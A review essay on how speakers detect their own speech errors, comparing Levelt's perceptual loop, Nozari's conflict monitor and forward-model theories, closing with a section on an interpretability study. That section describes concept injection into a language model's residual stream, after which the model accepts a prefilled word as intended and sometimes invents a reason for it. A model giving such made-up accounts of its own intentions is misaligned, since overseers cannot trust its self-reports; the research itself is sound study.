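Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, changed the heard word instead of hiding it. Swedish speakers named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. The words were often names of other colours. The speakers heard their own voices through sound-blocking headphones. On a few trials, someone who said *grå* (grey) heard a recording of themselves saying *grön* (green), or the other way round. The inserted word was always the one written on the screen, because saying that word is the natural mistake in this task. The speakers then saw the question "What did you say?"

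When the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the real word, participants noticed the swap only 32% of the time, even counting vague suspicions they mentioned in an interview afterwards. Across all the timings, they missed the swap on 91 trials. On 35 of these they reported the inserted word. On 15 they spontaneously corrected themselves, for instance by saying "gray" again. On another 27 they gave the word they had really said, but believed they were correcting an error. They therefore took the inserted word for their own on 85% of the unnoticed trials.

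Lind and colleagues conclude that speakers often don't know in detail what they mean before they speak, and listen to their own voice to work it out. They also see a problem for the inner loop, which should already have checked "grey" and found it correct. Either the loop doesn't operate while people speak aloud, or hearing can override it.

Much of the result is nonetheless what Levelt would expect of the outer loop. On the 42 trials with a correction, participants understood "green", judged it wrong and restored "grey", which they could do only if they still knew the right answer. The monitor compared the heard word with a correct target and raised a false alarm because the experimenters had changed what participants heard. The other 35 trials don't show that participants had lost track of what they meant, because they were asked what they had said. The experiment is stronger evidence about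 memory for one's own words. Whatever the inner loop had established about "grey" left too little trace to outweigh the word participants heard through their headphones.

In *Do We Know What We're Saying*, Meekings, Boebinger and colleagues (2015) object that people hear themselves mainly through the bones of the skull, and that Lind and colleagues reproduced only part of how one's own voice sounds. The playback was 8 to 10 decibels louder than normal speech, to cover any sound that leaked through the earmuffs, but it is unclear how much of the real word participants could still hear. The two Swedish words also sound alike, and both made sense as answers. Lind and colleagues themselves expect that someone who named a picture of a cat but heard "mat" would distrust what they heard.

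### When comprehension and self-monitoring come apart

If people detect their own errors by comprehending them, damage to comprehension should also damage self-monitoring. The main types of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage, seem to fit this prediction. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand poorly, and they tend to be less aware of their errors than people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting but whose comprehension is usually better. Nozari points out that Wernicke's aphasia also does more damage to word production, as when someone says "firple" for "cat", so poor comprehension may not fully explain the difference in awareness.

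Individual patients have been harder to reconcile with the theory. Marshall, Rappaport and Garcia-Bunuel described a woman whose ears worked but who did poorly at identifying sounds such as a kiss, a typewriter, a mooing cow or a familiar tune. She had also lost most of her ability to understand speech. Yet she corrected, or tried to correct, many of the sound errors in her own speech, though she ignored her errors of meaning.

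Others show the opposite pattern. Marshall, Robson, Pring and Chiat reported a patient who understood speech well but was poor at noticing errors in his own. Therapy helped him notice more errors but didn't improve his naming. Some patients with this problem can even notice errors in someone else's speech, so they can evidently use comprehension to detect errors, but for some reason this fails with their own speech.

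The case of G., a patient with Broca's aphasia, is more ambiguous. G. caught 84% of sound errors when listening, close to the 86% of healthy people, but successfully repaired only 38% of those in G.'s own speech. Gauvin and Hartsuiker treat the low repair rate as a failure of self-monitoring, but G. often made several attempts at a repair, which suggests that G. had noticed the error and couldn't produce the right sounds. The effect of noise is more informative. Noise reduced healthy speakers' self-monitoring but not G.'s, so G. seems to have relied entirely on some internal check.

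Studies of larger groups have had mixed results. Nickels and Howard found no correlation between comprehension and attempts at self-correction in 15 patients, although Roelofs later reanalysed their data and found that skills in producing and perceiving speech sounds were related. Dean and colleagues found a correlation between comprehension and self-monitoring in 48 patients. Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, studied 64 stroke survivors, who detected about 40% of their errors in naming pictures. Those who understood single words better caught more of their meaning errors. Detecting sound errors was instead associated with fluent speech and with performance on tests of mental control, such as repeating a series in reverse.

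The results for meaning fit a comprehension-based monitor and those for sound don't, but neither set is decisive. Most of the patients scored above 90% on the comprehension tests, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. The researchers also counted an error as detected only if the patient spontaneously rejected it or tried to fix it, so errors that patients noticed but didn't mention counted as missed.

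### Roelofs's defence and Nozari's reply

Roelofs argues that these patients don't refute the theory, because self-monitoring and listening to others use the same system with different inputs. Another person's speech enters through the ears, while in self-monitoring the sounds planned for production directly activate the corresponding sounds in the comprehension system. The woman who couldn't make sense of sounds may have lost the path from the ear but kept this internal one. Roelofs notes that she could still pick out pictures whose names rhymed, which requires some kind of inner speech.

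Roelofs explains the opposite pattern by the comparison that follows comprehension. Suppose a person sees a cat, selects the concept CAT and retrieves the word "dog". The planned sounds of "dog" activate the comprehension system, which recognises the word. An if-then rule checks whether that word belongs to the selected concept. If brain damage disrupts this check, the person can understand speech well and still miss their own errors.

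Damage to hearing alone wouldn't explain why the woman caught her errors of sound but ignored her errors of meaning. Mandal and colleagues note that she could still understand written words, so one would have expected her to catch the errors of meaning and miss the errors of sound. Roelofs can answer that different rules check different levels and that she had lost the rules for meaning. But because his theory includes a private input and a comparison that can fail separately, it can accommodate almost any combination of good or bad comprehension with good or bad self-monitoring. Levelt conceded in 1992 that the perceptual loop was hard to disconfirm, and these additions make it harder.

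Nozari replies that Roelofs is no longer defending a comprehension-based monitor. In her view, Levelt's theory was appealing for its simplicity, since it held that speakers consciously attend to their own words just as they attend to anyone else's. A monitor that depends on connections to the production system loses that simplicity, because listeners have no such connections to other speakers. She groups Roelofs's model with "production-perception" models, in which production and perception signals regulate each other.

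Roelofs replied in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that a monitor is comprehension-based if it uses the comprehension system, whether or not the process is conscious. His historical argument is the stronger one, because Levelt's model already had an inner loop that passed planned speech to the comprehension system, and speaking and listening already shared one store of words. Both sides agree that people listen to their overt speech, and disagree only about what checks speech before it is spoken.

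Nozari's more important objection is that a comparison needs two things that can differ, and production and comprehension may share the same representations of words. There is some evidence that people represent sounds separately for speaking and for hearing, so a monitor could compare those representations. But she knows of no evidence that people represent words separately for each. If production and comprehension use the same entry for "dog", comparing the word produced with the word understood means comparing the entry with itself, and the two will always match.

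Roelofs avoids this by comparing the understood word with the concept. Nozari thinks the route is needlessly long, because activation has to pass from the word down to its sounds, across to comprehension and back up to the word, when feedback within the production system could detect the error sooner. She also asks what applies the if-then rules. Roelofs answers that such rules are simple computations that researchers have implemented in networks of simulated neurons.

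She proposes instead that the monitor measures how strongly competing words are active, which requires no comparison with a target. Roelofs disputes her evidence from patients, partly because many of the patients rejected a word only after saying it and so could have heard the error.

### What the monitor compares speech with

Levelt's answer works better for wrong words than for mispronounced ones. In his 1992 example, a speaker who means TABLE and hears herself say "chair" notices that the meanings differ. But a non-word has no meaning to compare, and Levelt admits that he never developed a detailed account of how listeners recognise one as ill-formed. Nooteboom and Quené raise the same difficulty. To detect "bood" for "good", a monitor would seem to need the correct form of "good", and it's unclear how a central monitor would get it.

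Another question is why the speaker didn't say the right form if it was available. Nozari raises this against an older theory in which each stage of production checks its own output against a target. Levelt's theory avoids the problem for words because the target is a meaning. For sounds, Roelofs proposes that the monitor compares the sounds it recognises with the word form the speaker selected. This assumes that the error arose in assembling the sounds, not in selecting the form.

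An experiment by Slevc and Ferreira, in *Halting in Single Word Production*, suggests that sound matters more than Levelt's answer allows. People started to name a picture and had to stop if they heard or saw a different word. If the monitor compares meanings, people should have more trouble stopping when the word is similar in meaning to the picture's name, because the two are easier to confuse. Stopping was harder when the words sounded similar, but not when they had similar meanings. However, the words came from outside the speaker, and the inner loop may process its own input differently.

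*Some properties of mental speech preparation as revealed by self-monitoring (2024)* proposes, explicitly as speculation, that speakers first represent the sounds of a word as targets for hearing and only later as commands for the mouth. If so, a monitor would have a standard to check a sound against before anyone hears it. *Cortico-Cerebellar Monitoring of Speech Sequence Production* cites further evidence that inner and spoken speech differ in error patterns, repair speed and some of the brain activity that accompanies monitoring. This evidence makes Levelt's proposal of a single comparison for both loops look less likely.

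Some patients reject errors without seeming to have any target. They know "dog" is wrong but can't say what is right. Nozari cites a study by Schuchard and colleagues in which patients rejected semantic errors this way much more often than sound errors (38% against 8%). These rejections were also faster than repairs. The loop can explain some of these cases, because a speaker may have the concept CAT but be unable to find the word. It is harder to explain the case of a man who, after many attempts, said "igloo" correctly and then carried on correcting himself. If he had a clear target to compare his speech with, he should have recognised the word when he said it. His comparison may have been faulty, or he may have been monitoring in some other way.

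Even a perfect comparison would miss some errors. Levelt's speakers could also revise the message itself by comparing it with their broader purpose and with what the listener knew. In 30% of their repairs, they made a correct description clearer or more appropriate, as when someone changed "the middle" to "the middle of the paper". Listeners can also use general knowledge to catch errors, such as a politician's promise to "restore chaos and order", which Gauvin and Hartsuiker quote. But when a speaker mistakes an orange dot for a yellow one, her sentence says what she means and sounds normal, so she would have to look at the dot again to find the error.

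## Conflict between competing responses

Nozari's alternative to the perceptual loop relies on competition inside the production system. When someone tries to name a cat, the word "dog" also becomes somewhat active because cats and dogs share features. The speaker will probably say "cat" if it is much more active than "dog", but an error is more likely if the two are nearly level. A monitor could therefore treat close competition as a warning, without knowing the right word or comprehending anything. Nozari compares this to a smoke detector, which signals a probable fire without knowing what a fire is.

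The idea comes from research on simpler tasks, such as pressing one of two keys. In 2001, Botvinick and colleagues asked what makes people concentrate harder when a task requires it. Earlier theories described the effects of concentration but not what triggers it, so they in effect assumed a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. Conflict, the simultaneous activation of competing responses, is a trigger that a simple circuit could compute.

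### Two ways to measure conflict

In Botvinick's model, each possible response is a unit with an activation *a*, and competing units inhibit each other through connections with a negative weight *w*. Conflict is

$$\text{Conflict} = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, w_{ij}$$

With only two responses, conflict is the product of their activations times the strength of the inhibition between them. Activations below zero count as zero. If the inhibition has a strength of 1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30.

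Nozari points out a flaw in this measure, which gives 0.09 both for two responses tied at 0.3 and for a clear win by 0.9 to 0.1. Her models of speech instead use the difference between the two highest activations, with a smaller difference meaning more conflict. One version calculates conflict as ln(1/difference), which gives 0.2 for activations of 0.9 and 0.1, 2.3 for 0.6 and 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.30 and 0.29.

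The two formulas measure slightly different things. The product is high when both responses are strong, while the difference is small whenever neither is clearly stronger, which is closer to what most people would call uncertainty. Two barely active responses, at 0.02 and 0.01, therefore produce almost no conflict by the first formula and a great deal by the second.

### How later processing exposes a hasty response

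Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, used the product to explain how people notice they have pressed the wrong key. They simulated the flanker task, in which people see a row of letters and press one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. In the row SHS, the outer letters favour the wrong key.

In the simulation, the letters activate two response units, attention gradually strengthens the middle letter, and random noise affects every unit at every step. The network responds as soon as one response unit reaches a threshold. When the input is SHS, the outer letters and noise may push the S response over the threshold before attention has sufficiently strengthened the H. The network continues to process the letters after this error, so the H response grows while the S response is still active, and conflict rises. The difference in conflict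 between error and correct trials peaks about 80 milliseconds after the response. If the H response also reaches the threshold, the network corrects its error. After a correct response, further processing only strengthens the response already made, so nearly all the conflict on correct trials occurs before the response.

The evidence that exposes the error therefore arrives after the decision, and it comes from the same process that produced the error. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt and a colleague had earlier compared this process to a committee that announces a result before all the votes are in. In support of this, they found that people corrected more of their errors when the stimulus stayed visible longer.

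Yeung and colleagues then tested a detector that signals an error whenever the conflict after a response exceeds a threshold. In a simulation that favoured accuracy over speed, one threshold caught 75% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Because the network made only 90 errors in 1,000 trials, the detector would catch 68 errors but also flag 41 correct responses, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Conflict left over from before the response reduced the detector's accuracy, because it takes a few steps to die down. When the researchers excluded the first six steps after each response, about a tenth of a second, the detector caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. Rabbitt's participants caught 80% to 95% of their errors, and 7% to 9% of their alarms were false.

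People sometimes pressed the right key within 20 milliseconds of the wrong one, which is too soon for them to have detected the error first. The network does this too, because the correct response can reach the threshold without any detector. Reporting an error is much slower, and took young adults about 700 milliseconds on average in one of Rabbitt's studies. They reported 79% of their errors, but only 56% when another stimulus, which they had been told to ignore, appeared 150 milliseconds after the error. The new stimulus presumably disrupted the processing that would have exposed the error.

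The monitor may instead detect the late rise of the correct response, an internal correction that is itself a sign of an error, rather than the overlap between the two responses. Steinhauser (2008) built both kinds of monitor into Yeung and colleagues' network. They gave different predictions about how well people would report errors as they became more or less cautious in responding, and a flanker experiment favoured the monitor that detects internal corrections. But conflict more easily explains the patients who reject "dog" without being able to say "cat", because an internal correction would supply the right response, while conflict shows only that something is wrong. Both monitors would miss an error that further processing didn't overturn.

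### A conflict monitor for words

*Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, 2011) applied the idea to speech, using a model that Nozari also published that year with Dell and Schwartz. The model has layers for meaning features, words and speech sounds. A picture of a cat activates features such as FELINE, MEOWING and ANIMAL. Activation spreads from these features to the words that have them, from the words to their sounds, and back. After eight time steps, the model selects the most active word, and the monitor measures conflict by the difference in activation between the two most active words. The selected word then gets a large boost. After eight more steps, the model selects the most active first consonant, vowel and final consonant, and the monitor measures conflict again. It rejects the response if conflict is too high at either level.

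This gives the monitor access to word selection, whereas the perceptual loop can check only a finished string of sounds. But a warning at the moment of selection has the same limit as Fleming and Daw's first-order monitor. The model always selects the most active word, so the difference in activation can show that two words were close but not that the model selected the wrong one.

Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, get around this by letting the competition continue. In their version, activation builds up gradually, and the model selects a word at step 20 and checks again at step 25. If a different word is ahead by then, the model switches to it. In 50,000 simulated trials, this rule repaired 76% of errors and turned 1.8% of correct words into errors. Because only about 2% of the model's initial words are wrong, the rule would repair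 about 150 errors and introduce about 175 in every 10,000 words.

The results improve if the model makes the change only when conflict was also high at step 20. With a suitable threshold, it repaired 62% of errors and spoiled 0.7% of correct words, or about 125 repairs and 70 spoiled words in 10,000. Burgess and Nozari chose the threshold to match recorded speech, in which people typically repair 50% to 65% of their errors, so the match isn't evidence for the model. It is informative, though, that the model could repair that many errors with so few false alarms. Conflict at the moment of selection also separated errors from correct words better than conflict added up over the whole process. Average conflict was 2.6 standard deviations higher for errors than for correct words when measured at selection, and 1.5 higher when added up.

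### Why a damaged producer gives a poor alarm

A conflict monitor works only if errors look different from correct responses, which they do only if production usually works well. Suppose the right word normally wins by 0.5, and when a wrong word wins, it wins by 0.05. A monitor that flags any lead under 0.1 will work. Now suppose brain damage weakens the connections between meanings and words, so the right word typically wins by only 0.08. The same monitor will flag nearly every response, and no other threshold will reliably separate errors from correct responses once the leads vary from trial to trial.

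Nozari, Dell and Schwartz tested whether error detection depends on the speech production system in 29 people with aphasia. They estimated the strength of each patient's connections from the kinds of errors the patient made in naming pictures. Patients with stronger connections between meanings and words detected a larger share of their errors of meaning, and patients with stronger connections between words and sounds detected a larger share of their sound errors. Neither strength predicted detection of the other kind of error, and comprehension scores didn't predict detection of either kind. Hanley and colleagues found the same relationship for errors of meaning in 62 children. Nozari and colleagues also found a link between production and the detection of word errors in 20 English speakers using Spanish as a second language.

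Roelofs thinks these patients may simply have heard their errors, but Nozari answers that hearing wouldn't produce this pattern, because a monitor that receives only the finished word should not depend on which part of the production system is weak. The pattern is the best evidence for her account, although it is still a correlation. She also allows that people can set their thresholds differently. A patient who doesn't mind false alarms may catch many errors despite weak production, so she doesn't regard a missing correlation as conclusive evidence against the theory. That makes the theory harder to refute, much as Roelofs's additions do for the perceptual loop.

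In healthy people, the share of errors detected can fall or rise with difficulty. Yeung and colleagues reanalysed one of Rabbitt's experiments and found that people detected a smaller share of their errors in conditions where they made more of them, as the conflict theory predicts. In a speech experiment, people described cartoons of a haunted hotel room with sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window". They made more errors on the second object when it was related in meaning to the first, but they also repaired a larger share of them. Burgess and Nozari's model did not reproduce this increase, repairing 62% of errors on the first object and 59% on the second. Burgess and Nozari then added a loop that tracks average conflict at each position in the sentence and strengthens the input where conflict tends to be high, roughly as a speaker might concentrate harder on a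 difficult word. On this view, difficulty makes conflict a less reliable sign of error, but people can compensate by paying more attention.

### A brain signal within a tenth of a second

In the early 1990s, researchers recording electrical activity from the scalp discovered a negative voltage that appears over the front and middle of the head when people press the wrong key. This voltage, which they named the error-related negativity (ERN), begins around the time of the keypress, sometimes slightly before, and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. According to most evidence, it comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

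Yeung and colleagues argue that the ERN reflects conflict between responses, not a comparison of the response with the correct one, as many researchers had thought. In their simulation, conflict rises at about the same time as the ERN. The simulation also explains why the ERN is larger after errors on easy rows such as HHH than on difficult ones such as SHS, which at first seems to contradict the theory. Every letter in HHH supports the correct response, so that response becomes active quickly after the error and produces more conflict. On SHS, the outer letters slow its activation.

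That result was known before the simulation, but Yeung and colleagues also made a new prediction. On correct trials, conflict is high before the response, so a similar signal should appear then. In their experiment, an earlier negative voltage called the N2 matched this prediction and seemed to come from the same region. People whose N2 was more sensitive to conflicting letters also tended to have a larger ERN, with a correlation of 0.60.

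The ERN appears in speech too. Trewartha and Phillips (2013), in *Detecting self-produced speech errors before and after articulation*, showed 16 people words for 80 milliseconds each and asked them to swap certain sounds, such as saying "ribbed" when they read "ripped". Mistakes produced an ERN, as they had in two earlier picture-naming studies. In those studies, the ERN peaked 50 to 100 milliseconds after the speaker started the word, too early for the speaker to have heard and understood it. This timing rules out the outer loop as the source, but the inner loop could also have found the error by then.

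Nozari's stronger argument against comprehension is that the ERN doesn't require awareness. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes experiments in which people had to look away from a target that appeared on a screen. When they looked at it by mistake, they always corrected the eye movement but noticed only half of these errors. The ERN was equally large whether or not they noticed. In three typing experiments by Pinet and Nozari, people were unaware of 10% to 20% of the errors they had corrected. When the researchers hid the typed text, both noticed and unnoticed errors produced an ERN.

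Roelofs cites a review by Wessel, who found many studies in which the ERN was larger for noticed errors and few that were sensitive enough to show that awareness makes no difference. Nozari replies that her argument requires only that the ERN can occur without awareness, and that a larger ERN may be what makes people aware of an error. Her reply holds, but it counts only against a comprehension monitor that has to be conscious, and Roelofs denies that it has to be.

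A second signal, the error positivity or Pe, follows awareness of errors more closely. It is a positive voltage that peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after the response, and in the eye-movement experiments it appeared clearly only when people noticed their errors. In another experiment, people made hasty judgments of brightness and then said whether each had been right. The researchers used money to encourage them to report errors more or less readily. The size of the Pe varied with these reports, but the size of the ERN did not. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that the ERN is part of the rapid processing that corrects errors, while the Pe is part of explicit detection. If so, people don't notice an error just because the brain has corrected it internally, and some further process has to evaluate it.

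### Does the anterior cingulate detect conflict?

Even if conflict causes the ERN, the anterior cingulate may not measure that conflict. Roelofs thinks the region controls attention and performance rather than monitoring for conflict. He draws on a theory by Holroyd and Coles in which other parts of the brain detect the error and a drop in dopamine signals it to the cingulate. The ERN would then occur when an error signal reaches the cingulate, and that signal could come from any monitor, including one that uses comprehension.

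Roelofs's first objection concerns a finding that had seemed to support the conflict theory. Distracting letters or arrows slow people down less if the previous trial also had conflicting distractors. Botvinick and colleagues had explained this by proposing that conflict makes people focus more narrowly on the next trial. Lamers and Roelofs added neutral trials, whose distractors favour neither response. Distractors were as disruptive after a neutral trial as after a conflicting one, but more disruptive after a trial on which all the items agreed. Roelofs infers that people relax when they expect agreement, and that conflict does not cause the effect.

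In experiments by Jiménez and Méndez, which Nozari cites, participants said they expected a conflicting trial after a long run without conflict, yet distractors disrupted them most at that point. This is good evidence against conscious expectation as the cause of the effect, but it doesn't explain Lamers and Roelofs's result. Neutral trials also lack a competing response, so they should have relaxed people's attention as much as trials on which everything agrees.

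Roelofs also argues from brain scans. He and his colleagues found more activity in the anterior cingulate on neutral trials than on trials with agreement, although neither kind involves response conflict. In another study, the region became active when a cue indicated what kind of trial to expect, before there was anything to respond to. A region that only measured conflict should not behave this way, though one with several functions might. Nozari notes that the anterior cingulate is not uniform and probably has more than one function.

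Other studies found that the ERN shrank as conflict grew. Burle and colleagues measured the electrical activity of muscles in both hands and took a shorter gap between the two responses to mean more conflict. Nozari replies that they used the product formula, which can give the same value when two responses are equally active as when one is much stronger, and that the muscle activity for the two responses didn't overlap in their data. She also argues that a strongly active wrong response would take longer to overturn, so a longer gap needn't mean less conflict.

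Zheng, Roelofs and colleagues studied bilingual speakers naming pictures. The speakers made more errors when switching from their second language to their first than when switching the other way, but their ERN was smaller. Nozari answers that an error signal should depend on how far conflict on error trials exceeds conflict on correct ones. If a switch raises conflict on every trial, high conflict is a less reliable sign of an error, and the signal should be weaker.

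This answer makes the conflict theory's predictions ambiguous. Greater conflict can imply either a weaker error signal or more detection, depending on whether one considers the difference in conflict between errors and correct responses or the total conflict. In *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection*, Declerck, Lemhofer and Grainger use the theory to predict that bilinguals will repair more words from the wrong language just after a switch, because interference is greatest then. The perceptual loop theory predicts fewer repairs, because switching also impairs comprehension. Declerck and colleagues favor the conflict theory. Nozari acknowledges that researchers don't yet understand brain signals such as the N2 in speech. Interference made naming harder in two experiments from her laboratory, but it reduced the N2 in one and increased it in the other.

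Gauvin, Hartsuiker and colleagues scanned people's brains to look for the monitor while they either recited tongue twisters, with noise blocking their voices, or listened to someone else recite them. Detecting errors activated the anterior cingulate and neighbouring frontal regions in both conditions. This fits both Roelofs's view that the anterior cingulate receives signals from different monitors and Gauvin and Hartsuiker's proposal that conflict can reveal errors in comprehension as well as production. However, in the part of the brain that processes speech sounds, activity was lower for errors than for correct speech wherever there was a reliable difference. Gauvin and colleagues had reasoned that a comprehension-based monitor would make activity there higher for errors.

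Recordings from single neurons show that brains represent the balance between competing responses. Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to choose between two responses by smell. Before the rats learned the result of a choice, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired differently depending on whether it was right or wrong. Their activity matched the difference between two running totals of evidence at the moment of choice, which is close to Nozari's measure of conflict. Kiani and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of monkeys that judged the motion of dots and could sometimes take a smaller, certain reward instead. When the monkeys took the certain reward, the neurons' firing was midway between its usual levels for the chosen and unchosen options.

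Neither region is the anterior cingulate. Yeung and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys that do show error-related activity in the cingulate, though another study found such activity in a nearby area that controls eye movements. Wherever the activity occurs, it could mean that the region detects the error or that it receives a signal about the error from another region. Nozari's model of speech is compatible with either result, because it requires a mechanism that detects conflict but doesn't require that mechanism to be in a particular region.

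### What a conflict monitor misses

The monitor is independent of the producer only in how it reads the signal. A separate process compares the producer's activations with a threshold, and this process can change while the producer stays the same. In the brightness experiment, money changed how readily people reported errors. But the monitor contains no information of its own about cats or dogs, so its output can only be as informative as the competition between the words.

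The problem is clear if we compare four attempts to name a cat, using the same activations as before.

| What the speaker says | "Cat" | "Dog" | Product | Logarithm of 1/difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat", easily | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| "Cat", with difficulty | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| "Dog", with "cat" close behind | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| "Dog", with no close rival | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 |

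Both formulas ignore which word is ahead, so any threshold that catches the close error will also reject the difficult but correct answer. Some of the repairs in Levelt's recordings that changed nothing may have been false alarms of this kind. Correct responses can also produce an ERN, and Riès and colleagues found one in picture naming that was smaller and earlier than the ERN for errors. Waiting briefly after the response helps, as it did in Yeung and colleagues' simulation, because the right word's lead usually grows while a wrong word's lead shrinks.

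More processing time does not help detect the error in the last row. The fourth speaker may have learned the wrong word or mistaken the animal for a dog, and in either case the production system works exactly as it does when someone names a dog correctly. Further processing of the same mistaken belief or misperceived picture only strengthens the wrong response, which reduces conflict.

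## Comparing an output with a prediction of it

A conflict monitor has no information about what the output should be, so it can't distinguish a confident error from a confident success. In other theories, the monitor compares the output with a prediction of it. This idea comes from research on movement, in which Wolpert and others proposed that the brain predicts the result of each action while carrying it out. They call the part that makes the prediction a *forward model*.

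Suppose a singer wants to sing a note of 200 hertz. Her brain sends a command to the muscles of her larynx and a copy of that command to the forward model. The forward model predicts what the command will produce, a note of 200 hertz, before any sound reaches her ears. If the note she then hears is only 190 hertz, perhaps because she has a cold, the difference of −10 is the error signal, and her brain uses it to raise the pitch. If *u* is the command, *f*(*u*) the predicted result and *s* the actual one, the error signal is

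$$e = s - f(u)$$

Now suppose she wants 200 hertz but mistakenly sends the command for 220. The forward model bases its prediction on that command, so it predicts 220. She hears 220, and the error signal is zero. To catch this error, the monitor would have to compare the sound with something that existed before the command, such as the note she wanted. Theories of speech differ in how early their standard of comparison arises, and so in which errors they can explain.

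### Targets for the ear and the mouth

Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe two theories that apply this idea to speech sounds. The older one is DIVA (Directions Into Velocities of Articulators), a computer model of how people learn and control speech. When a speaker selects a sound, DIVA activates the movements for it and, separately, expectations of how it should sound and feel. These expectations inhibit groups of simulated neurons called error maps, while the actual sensations excite them. The remaining activity is the difference between the expectations and the sensations, and DIVA converts it into a corrective movement.

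DIVA bases its predictions on the selected sound, not on the movements, so it can detect a badly pronounced "g". It can't detect the error in "bood" for "good" if the speaker selected "b", because the predicted sound is then also "b".

Hickok's hierarchical state feedback control model adds a check before the speaker makes any sound. In this model, a word activates both an auditory target, which represents how the word should sound, and a motor program for saying it. The target excites the matching motor program, and an active motor program inhibits the target it would produce. The right program therefore switches off the target. If a program for "b" becomes active instead of one for "g", the target for "g" stays on and keeps exciting the program for "g". This leftover activity signals the error and helps to correct it. The same process operates for syllables and for smaller units of sound.

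This model can catch "bood" before anyone hears it, because the target comes from the word "good" and doesn't depend on the faulty motor program. But if the speaker has retrieved "dog" instead of "cat", the target and the program both come from "dog", so they cancel out as if there were no error.

There is good evidence that the brain predicts the sound of its own speech. The auditory cortex responds less when people speak than when they listen to recordings of themselves. This effect, called speaking-induced suppression, would be expected if a prediction cancels the expected sound. When experimenters alter the voice that speakers hear, activity in the auditory cortex rises in proportion to the alteration, as it would if the activity represented the difference between the predicted and actual sound. Gauvin and Hartsuiker object that this rise shows only that the auditory cortex processes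 sound. Neither result shows that people use this difference to notice a wrong word.

Tian and Poeppel looked for evidence that the brain predicts the sound of speech even when a person makes no sound. They recorded the magnetic fields of participants' brains while the participants spoke aloud or imagined speaking. In both cases, the auditory cortex responded about 170 milliseconds after the estimated time of the movement. Participants had been asked to imagine the movements without the sound, but Gauvin and Hartsuiker doubt that anyone can do this, so the response may have come from deliberately imagining the sound rather than predicting it. The response also resembled the one to real speech, whereas Hickok's model predicts suppression.

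Some evidence comes from people with conduction aphasia, who speak fluently, understand speech and notice their errors, but make many sound errors and have trouble repeating made-up words. The usual explanation is damage to the link between auditory targets and motor programs, and a computer model with separate auditory and motor units reproduced the pattern well. These patients may notice their errors because their auditory targets are intact, or simply because they hear the errors. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation of the right cerebellum, where forward models may operate, slowed people's speech and caused more sound errors. This suggests that the cerebellum helps produce speech sounds, but not necessarily that it checks them.

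### Predicting meaning and grammar

Choosing the wrong word doesn't produce a sensation until the speaker says it, so it is unclear what a forward model would predict when the word is chosen. Pickering and Garrod proposed that speakers predict the meaning, grammar and sounds of what they are about to say, and compare each prediction with the result as soon as both are available.

In their theory, the intention to name a cat starts two processes. One slowly retrieves the word, its grammar and its sounds. The other uses the intention and past experience to make a quick, rough prediction, for instance that the word will be a noun for a furry pet and start with a "k" sound. If the slow process retrieves "dog", the result conflicts with the prediction and the speaker can correct it. Listeners use the same system to predict what other people will say.

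Most of the evidence concerns listeners. People who hear "The man wanted to ride" look at a picture of a bike before the sentence ends, and those who hear "The girl wanted to ride" look at a carousel. When Dutch listeners expect a particular noun, their brains respond to an adjective whose gender doesn't fit it. Another experiment seemed to show that people predict sounds, because they reacted to "a" where they expected "an", but nine laboratories together failed to replicate it. The other results don't show that speakers compare their own words with a prediction, and Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that other models explain these results without any comparison.

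The prediction must also arrive before the word, yet be detailed enough to reveal errors in the word. A prediction that leaves out whether a consonant is voiced can't reveal a "t" in place of a "d". But if the prediction includes everything, the speaker already has the right answer and has no obvious need for the slow process.

Meyer and Hagoort question whether a prediction is useful if it comes from the same mechanism as the utterance. Its usefulness depends on where the error arises. Random noise in the slow process can produce "dog" without affecting the prediction, so a comparison can catch the error. But a speaker who mistakes the animal for a dog, or who has always used the word wrongly, will both predict and say "dog", because the prediction draws on the same intention and past experience.

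### Planting an intention in a language model

Lind and colleagues replaced the word speakers heard, but they couldn't change what the speakers had meant to say. With a language model, researchers can try to change both. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Researchers call text inserted this way a *prefill*. The user's next message asked whether the model had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that it was an accident.

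To make the word look intended, Lindsey used *concept injection*. He recorded the numbers in the model's residual stream just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for 100 other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. He added this pattern to the residual stream at the positions of the sentence, before the inserted reply. Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intentional more often, and sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought it to mind.

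Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, at various layers and strengths, and used another model to judge whether each answer disowned the word. He reports a significant reduction in disowning within a certain range of layers, and the reduction was largest slightly past the middle of the model. He plots the rates but gives no figures. He tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and versions of them trained to avoid refusals. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the others showed it to some degree.

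Three controls make the result more convincing. Lindsey injected a random other word as a baseline, to show that the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't overwritten it. In the third control, he injected the matching pattern after the inserted word, during the question about whether it was an accident. This did not produce a similar reduction, so the effect depends on the model representing "bread" before the word appears.

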